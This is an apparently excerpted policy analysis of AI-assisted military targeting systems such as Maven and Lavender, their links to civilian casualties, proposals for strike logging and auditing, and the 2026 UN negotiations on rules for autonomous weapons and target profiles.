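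Whitworth has also said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using Maven, outperformed the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell of 2,000 people. If such a team had to review 1,000 targets in a day and everyone worked twelve hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. At 5,000 targets, it would get less than three. The military has not said that one team reviews them all, and staff may discard many at a glance. Still, Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. He may have changed his mind because the software had worked well for him, which would be a reason to trust it on average but would not verify any particular match.

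The largest published figure comes from Israel. In a slide shown at a land warfare conference in London in mid-2026, Miki Edelstein, a reserve major general and an executive at the arms company Elbit Systems, credited the army's command system, Tzayad, with 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets" between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. That is just over 1,000 a day. The Guardian reported the slide, and Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata* relays its account. Elbit told the Guardian that the number covered overall operational data and system activity, not actual enemy targets or attacks.

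If Elbit is right, nobody can use the figure to work out how long a person spent on each target. Formosa Deportiva's *Sistema de comando israelí identificó 850,000 objetivos* recounts that Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, took the figure at face value and compared it with Gaza's prewar totals of 2.2 million people and 300,000 buildings. He suggested that the army had at some point targeted close to half of them or more. But the comparison proves little, because the slide also covered Lebanon and other fronts, and a system that detects things in real time may count the same vehicle many times.

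Bryant's other, stronger objection was that staff would struggle to assess even 50 targets a day properly for the risk to civilians, so they could not have assessed 1,000. Edelstein's presentation also credited the system with cutting the time to deliver supporting fire from 40 or 50 minutes to between one and seven, and listed more than 46,000 joint strikes based on real-time intelligence. Edelstein stressed that a person makes the final decision on every attack. In one minute, a person can make that decision but can do little to check whether the information behind it is true.

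Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). More time would help only if the reviewer had other information to consider. The 20 seconds reported for Lavender would be too short for any serious check, but an hour spent rereading the phone records that produced the score might not be much better. The duty to verify, as Sari describes it, includes assessing whether the information is reliable. To do that, a reviewer needs a second source or some knowledge of how the first one fails.

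An army could measure how often its reviewers catch wrong targets. Airport scanners sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. Targeting staff could slip known non-targets into a training queue that runs at a realistic speed, and count how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approved 80 of 100, commanders would know that the human check removed only a fifth of such errors.

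### Investigation after a strike

On 1 April 2018 an American drone struck a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The military's internal investigation concluded that their identities might never be known, but a reporter for The Intercept later met their relatives in Mogadishu. According to his account in Truthout, an American news site, the woman was called Luul and her daughter Mariam. Luul's brother had been the first person to reach the wreck, and the family was still waiting for the Pentagon to contact them.

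Without the reversal, the strike would still be recorded as five correct identifications. Investigators often lack the evidence to correct such records. After strikes near Jamaame in southern Somalia in November 2025, residents described civilian deaths, but Africa Command decided the evidence did not show that its strikes were more likely than not responsible. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* notes that the command did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency counted 12 civilian deaths there over three days of air strikes and ground fighting, but could not tell from its data which force had caused each one. Finding a claim unproven therefore does not establish that the dead were fighters.

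Even when a military accepts that it killed a civilian, it may not know what part software played. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was a few metres away. The strike was one of a wave against more than 85 targets. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. Two years later, when Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology officer had described.

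Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says that none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target. Al-Rawi's case shows why they should. If the car was a lawful target, the profile may have been right and the failure was not noticing a man beside it. But investigators need to know whether the wrong car was chosen, and if so, whether that was because of a model's output, an analyst's judgement or an old file.

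The 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, left a similar puzzle. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

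If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly recognized a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A test of how well the model finds vehicles would count this detection as a success.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi's article also contains the first attempt to measure what happened to civilians after Maven arrived in a country. In Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the version on Airwars' own site, he dates its introduction at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017, again following Manson. Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so he could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

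| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

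One strike on a crowded house could account for much of the rise in deaths per strike. The shares of strikes that harmed civilians are also based on small numbers, about nine of 64 (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five), and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The counts come from local reports and other public sources, so they may miss deaths in places that reporters can't reach.

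Changes other than Maven could also have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Because the rules were loosened before December 2017, the "before" period includes some months under the new rules.

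The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI from other factors. Shabibi doesn't claim that it can, and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. With that information, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, though commanders might have used Maven in the harder cases, which would skew the results.

His narrower conclusion, that the record offers no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound. It matters because Maven's supporters say it does reduce harm. A Palantir spokesperson, responding to the article, called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures don't refute this, since deaths might have risen even further without Maven. But they do show that the military having the software is not enough to support a claim of greater precision.

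Maven could also have increased deaths without raising the error rate per strike, because its purpose was to find more targets, faster. If it allowed commanders to carry out strikes they would otherwise have had no time or information for, any assessment of Maven should count the civilians who died in those strikes.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, American bombs hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing almost 200 people. The United States was using AI for targeting in that war, and Airwars reported in March that Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Claude inside it, was assisting this work. But this doesn't establish that any AI system proposed, ranked or checked the school as a target. The reported problem was out-of-date intelligence, and staff working by hand from an old record could have made the same mistake.

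AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. A planner with thousands of targets, rather than a few dozen, might have trusted the old record without comparing it with recent satellite pictures. This suspicion is reasonable but so far unconfirmed. To confirm it, an investigator would need to know who or what put the building on the list, when its record was last updated, and what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen.

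If the record was the problem, a reviewer would have found that the file matched the picture, and only someone who questioned whether the file was still accurate could have stopped the attack.

### The double black box

The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, describes the wider problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). She argues that national security operations are already a black box to the public, and often to legislators and courts, because governments keep them secret. A learned model adds a second black box, because even its users may be unable to say how it reached an answer. When a government uses such a model in a secret operation, the operation is hidden from outsiders, and the officials who might be called to account for it can't fully see what the software is doing.

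The two boxes need different remedies, because an army could publish every strike without knowing why a model gave one man a high score, and its engineers could understand a model that the public didn't know existed. The conflicting answers about al-Rawi suggest a third problem, which is easier to fix. Central Command apparently could not tell whether the software had helped choose a particular strike.

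Decisions made with targeting software ought to be easier to investigate than those made by people alone. A system can automatically store the data it received, the model version, the threshold, the score, what the reviewer saw on screen, how long she looked at it and whether she approved. Months later, an investigator could run the same version on the same data to see whether it gave the same score, which is impossible with an analyst's judgement. The investigator could also search the log for everyone else affected by the same mistake, such as people flagged through a second-hand phone.

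In 2025 Whitworth said that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. If such a label had stayed with the intelligence through the strike and been kept in the file afterwards, the military could have answered the question about al-Rawi in minutes.

A log helps only if somebody keeps all of it. Storing the score without the video, or the video without the model version, makes it impossible to repeat the calculation. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the log also has to include the answer that the officer read. An army might also want to alter an embarrassing record. To make changes detectable, engineers can give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each log entry when the system creates the entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entry, but an inspector who is later allowed to read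 the entry can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has changed it.

Tools meant to explain a model's answer also need testing. One common kind colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled the internal numbers of trained models, which destroyed what they had learned, and found that some of these tools produced much the same colouring as before. A reviewer might therefore think the colouring explained how the model worked when it only traced the outlines of an object, such as a truck.

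There is a good case for better auditing of the software. A complete log could show that a model gave a man a score of 0.93 and that a reviewer looked at him for 40 seconds without opening the second source, but it can't show whether he was a member of the group. Somebody has to talk to the people who knew him to find that out, and the American military has been reducing the staff who might do it. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent, and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

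## Can rules govern target profiles?

Investigators often can't tell after a strike whether the profile matched the right person, so some organisations want governments to restrict profiles in advance. In a November 2019 policy note, Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed rules for every system that determines where and when to apply force using sensor data that no person has evaluated.

Moyes would ban weapons whose profiles describe people. He would also ban profiles built through machine learning if commanders don't know which conditions will trigger force, because those commanders can't judge what else might match the profile. A profile could change after activation only if a human commander approved the change. Users of all other systems would have duties, though Moyes put several of these to governments as questions about what they would accept. Users would have to control the area and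 duration of an attack, set how many times the weapon may strike, and activate it while their legal judgement still applied.

The ICRC proposes similar rules. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their use, and would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Most of these limits already match military practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC wants to write this practice into law because it sees the constraints loosening.

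Limits on area, duration and number of strikes work even if nobody can read the profile. Suppose a weapon wrongly matches one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines. If a commander switches it on for an hour beside a road that carries 50 civilian vehicles an hour, it will produce, on average, one false match in every twenty such uses. If she leaves it on for two days along ten such roads, it will examine 24,000 civilian vehicles and produce about 24 false matches. A limit of two strikes would mean at most two wrong strikes, whatever the error rate.

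### The landmine precedent

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows that governments can regulate what triggers a weapon. It covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A soldier may still set off a Claymore, a mine that fires steel balls, by pressing a switch, but may not rig it to a tripwire. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper uses almost the same words in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The proposed ban also includes weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person, which would cover a weapon that uses a camera to recognise people at a distance.

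Governments restricted anti-personnel mines before they banned them. A 1996 protocol to the CCW limited where long-lived mines could be placed and how long scattered ones could last. Armies had to keep the long-lived mines inside fenced, marked and monitored areas, and at least 90 percent of those scattered from aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct within 30 days. The protocol covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a government could argue that a mine with another main purpose was exempt. The 1997 treaty banning the mines dropped the word "primarily".

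A treaty can also require a weapon to have a target profile. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. But it sets no standard for how well a submunition must distinguish a tank from a bus.

The mine ban has weaknesses as a precedent. It depends on what designers intended, so it leaves out anti-vehicle mines that a skipping child can set off. The ICRC's clause is broader because it covers weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people, but it would probably still allow a profile of vehicles that people sometimes match. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can recognise a banned mine, count a stockpile and watch a state destroy it, but one of two identical drones may be legal and the other illegal because of the software loaded that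 morning.

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Since 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it, citing the threat from Russia. The ICRC points to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. That success may be hard to repeat, because few armies depended on blinding lasers, while several already see autonomy as essential.

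### What states agreed in Geneva

The 128 states in the CCW decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new treaty there. In December 2021, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct instead. The conference settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

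In 2023 the parties asked the group of governmental experts to agree on elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be a treaty. The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Versions from May and December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The draft report of July 2026 omitted this restriction. The ICRC asked states to restore it, because other objects, such as a bus that briefly carries troops, may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes.

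In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty described the draft's paragraph on human control. It still called for restrictions on the type of target, as well as on matters such as time, space, scale and number of engagements. It also allowed only humans to change the system's target and mission parameters, and required that people be able to deactivate the system. States would therefore have had to consider target types, but the draft did not rule out any type, including people.

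| | Article 36 | ICRC | UN draft, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of people | Ban | Ban | No specific ban |
| Profiles that users can't understand | Ban on learned profiles if commanders don't know what will trigger force | Ban on weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires |
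| Profiles that change during use | Ban unless a commander approves the change | Treated as a cause of unpredictability | Only a human may change target and mission parameters |
| Type of target | No general limit on objects | Only military objectives by nature | One of several restrictions to apply |
| Place, duration and scale | Users control them | Limits on each | Further restrictions to apply |

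The United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions in the last week of talks, diplomats told Reuters (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Defense News, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The changes removed references to the design and development of autonomous weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to a Washington Post account based on information from Human Rights Watch and relayed by the Cypriot newspaper Politis (*Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*). The final text still recognises that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law of war.

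The states also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Docherty had wanted "human" to apply to both judgment and control, presumably because software can exercise control too. According to a United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

Removing explainability and traceability matters more for target profiles. If users can't explain why a weapon matched something, and nobody has to keep a record of the match, it is hard to show that anyone exercised judgement over it. In den Bosch did tell delegates that the report's measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a commander might meet that requirement with good test results, without knowing how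 the profile works.

On the last day, he also explained for the record how the group had understood its definition of an autonomous weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If people choose a category of targets and the system decides which members of it to strike, the system falls within the definition. By contrast, the people carrying out the attack choose a "specific group of targets" themselves, and his example was a particular military formation.

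The positions behind this compromise were far apart. The United States prefers something closer to guidelines because it considers the existing law of war sufficient. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months, and two diplomats said the United States had formally approached at least six countries for support. India and Turkey also oppose a binding treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

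The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the group finished. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce humanitarian harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. He wanted states to base negotiations on what remained, and warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve their differences.

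Support for a treaty had grown, though the available counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries in favour of new law in 2021. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate based on the group's text. Of these, 66 were CCW members, just over half of the total. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the November conference, says that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty.

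The widest support came from the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In October 2026 it approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by the Turkish outlet A News. The committee can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states. A government can also support a resolution more easily than accept a treaty that restricts its own weapons.

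Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations but did not get them. Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, delegates instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

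The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and can recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The new mandate's word, "elaborate", also appeared in the 2021 mandate, but there it applied only to "possible measures". The parties now have a single instrument to write, a deadline and an agreed set of elements to start from. This is progress, but it doesn't commit them to any limit on what a target profile may describe.

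Supporters of a treaty could also leave the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Without its consensus rule, they could add a ban on profiles of people, which the UN draft lacked, and restore the limit to objects that are military by nature. They would probably do so without the United States and Russia. Such a treaty would bind its members and might also restrain other states, but the recent departures from the mine ban suggest that members with a hostile neighbour may not feel able to keep their promises.

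### Software that only suggests targets

Even a strong treaty based on these elements would not cover Lavender or most uses of Maven. The GGE on LAWS characterisation covers only systems that can engage a target themselves, and software that produces a list for officers cannot do that. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability would widen the coverage slightly, since a Patriot battery that can fire by itself would presumably count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew is using manual mode.

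In den Bosch's treatment of groups could leave a larger gap. Suppose software scores a population, an officer approves the 500 highest-scoring people in an afternoon, and drones search for and attack those people without further human intervention. A government could argue that the officer had determined a "specific group of targets", which would put the drones outside the definition. A critic could answer that the software had chosen the group and the officer had only approved it. In den Bosch said that the personnel must themselves have determined the group, which supports the critic, but he did not explain how much thought that requires.

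Two organisations want to stop militaries from using such software for targeting, at least for now. In March 2026, Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* called on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI systems until they have agreed rules. Moyes, who wrote it with Albane Guyot, wants those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to keep records that make targeting traceable and disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. People would have a right to keep their personal data out of military systems. A resident of Gaza or Somalia probably could not use this right against an enemy's intelligence agency, but it could restrain companies that sell phone data.

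Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for informal UN talks in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure that targeting systems don't rely on unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights, and that they aren't used at a speed or scale beyond what human users can mentally handle.

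A moratorium would have to define "basis". An officer who reads a score, checks a second source and decides for herself might reasonably say that her judgement was the basis for an attack, but an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man might say the same. The moratorium would need a test to distinguish these cases, such as whether the file contains enough evidence to justify the attack without the score. An army could apply that test today, and an investigator could apply it later if the army kept the file.

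Both proposals also treat very different uses alike. A pause would stop the use of software that finds Russian artillery for Ukraine, whose results soldiers can check with a drone, as well as membership scores, whose errors may never be discovered. Moyes and Guyot respond to claims about the technology's benefits by pointing to a pattern of more attacks with little human evaluation, and they argue that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh actual harm. This is a good reason to distrust general promises of precision, but a weaker reason to stop using a tank detector in a war fought mostly between armies. A ban limited to scoring people would fit the evidence better.

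Human Rights Watch's strongest legal argument rests on the existing duty to take feasible precautions. Officers under fire may have less time to verify a target. But an army that uses software to generate targets faster than its staff can check them has created its own shortage of time, and Human Rights Watch argues that it should not be able to use that shortage as an excuse. This argument already applies to decision-support software and doesn't need a new treaty.

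### National rules

Until states agree on something binding, most detailed rules will come from national policy. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or profiles of people.

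The directive does treat people and objects differently. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt, but a weapon that selected people would have to go through this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Weapons must also complete attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. These limits are close to what Article 36 and the ICRC want, except that they can be as wide as the commander intends.

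The directive requires new testing if machine learning or an update changes how a weapon operates. But it governs weapons, so it mostly doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, and it expressly excludes mines. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI, applies to AI across defence. A policy this broad can cover a targeting database, but it gives less guidance on what a target profile may contain.

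Governments can change such policies without anyone else's consent, and people harmed by an attack usually can't enforce them. Voluntary international declarations have similar limits. Human Rights Watch also objects that the declarations' abstract language about "responsibility" could obscure legal duties that states already have.

### Rules for profiles that nobody can read

An inspector can read the target profile of a mine but not that of a neural network. If Article 36's ban on learned profiles required commanders to know which features trigger a match, it would rule out almost every modern image recogniser, even one that identifies tanks very reliably. Moyes also gives a looser test, under which commanders must be able to assess the conditions that will produce false positives. A commander who has learned from trials that a recogniser sometimes marks fuel tankers as targets, but hardly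 ever buses, knows something useful about those conditions even if she can't explain the mistakes.

The looser test is more workable, but it depends on trials, which reveal only the false positives that testers look for. It also makes a ban much harder to enforce, because any army can claim to have tested enough. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring test results for particular civilian objects in the places where an army plans to use the weapon, and by requiring users to hold fire outside the tested conditions.

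Some systems have no single profile for an inspector to read. One model may find a vehicle in a video, another may link it to a phone, a language model may summarise the file, and a filter may select which cases an officer sees. Human Rights Watch notes that opacity can come from the interaction between such components. Regulators could still define the profile as everything the complete system flags. Testers could feed it invented cases, change one detail at a time and record which ones reach the officer's screen. This would miss a lot, but it would test the whole system that officers use, including the filter.

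A ban on profiles that change during use would cover a weapon that learns in flight, but it might not stop a supplier from sending a new model every week. In theory a person approves each update, but she may know only that average accuracy has improved. The UN wording might also be read broadly. In September, Turkey's delegate said she understood the rule on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised. She mentioned navigation and self-protection, but if the authorised target were "military vehicles", a government might argue that a weapon could adjust its own definition of a military vehicle.

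An army could treat each updated version of a target profile as a new profile. Engineers would run the old and new versions on a fixed set of test cases and have people examine every case where the results differ. Suppose an update corrects 100 of the old version's errors on 10,000 cases but introduces 40 new ones, reducing the total by 60. If 30 of the new errors are ambulances misidentified as army trucks, a commander may still want to reject the update, but the overall error rate would not show her those mistakes. These checks take little work once the test set exists, but an army under attack may be reluctant to wait for them when the enemy has just changed its camouflage.

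Secrecy is harder to overcome. Turkey also stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Armies have a good reason to keep target profiles secret, because an enemy who knew a profile could avoid matching it or make civilian vehicles match it. So even a treaty with clear limits might leave each government to judge its own compliance.

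Traceability can help without making the profile public. The log described earlier would let a court, a parliamentary committee or a military inspector with security clearance examine a strike months later. Outsiders would still have to trust the inspector, and a government that breaks the rules may not appoint one. Removing traceability from the UN text does not stop a state from keeping logs, but it leaves other states with no agreed wording to cite if that state keeps none.

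A defence ministry is in the best position to demand such records before it buys the software. According to the meeting page kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a SIPRI report on military procurement identifies buying as the stage at which armies specify how people will work with a system, carry out legal reviews and check that it performs as required. A contract could require the supplier to disclose where its training labels came from, report errors separately for different places and civilian objects, give notice of every update and preserve old versions. It could also give investigators access that trade secrets would otherwise block. Human Rights Watch lists proprietary secrets among the causes of opacity, so without such terms even the army may not know how the software works.

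Contract terms can't replace a treaty. Usually only the buyer can enforce them, and a ministry in a hurry may accept weak ones. They also don't cover software that armies write themselves, as Israel's intelligence units reportedly did. But procurement rules apply to targeting databases as well as missiles, so a government can use them for decision-support software now, while it waits for the talks due to finish in 2028.

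These measures all work better if governments judge each use separately instead of approving or rejecting a technology as a whole. Human Rights Watch argues that people who treat AI as a single weapon misunderstand what it is. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has written scenarios for delegates that place autonomous weapons in specific settings on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions about each. A commander working through one has to consider who else is in the area and how long the weapon will run. She could ignore both if the only question were whether the weapon is legal.

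Judging uses one by one gives armies room to find each new use acceptable. The mine ban avoided this by prohibiting a type of trigger everywhere, including places where a careful army might have used it safely. A similar ban on profiles of people would be easier to apply than case-by-case judgement, although it would forbid some attacks on soldiers that the law now allows. The same profile of an object can be safe at sea and dangerous on a road, so limits on place and time would prevent more harm than a list of approved weapons.
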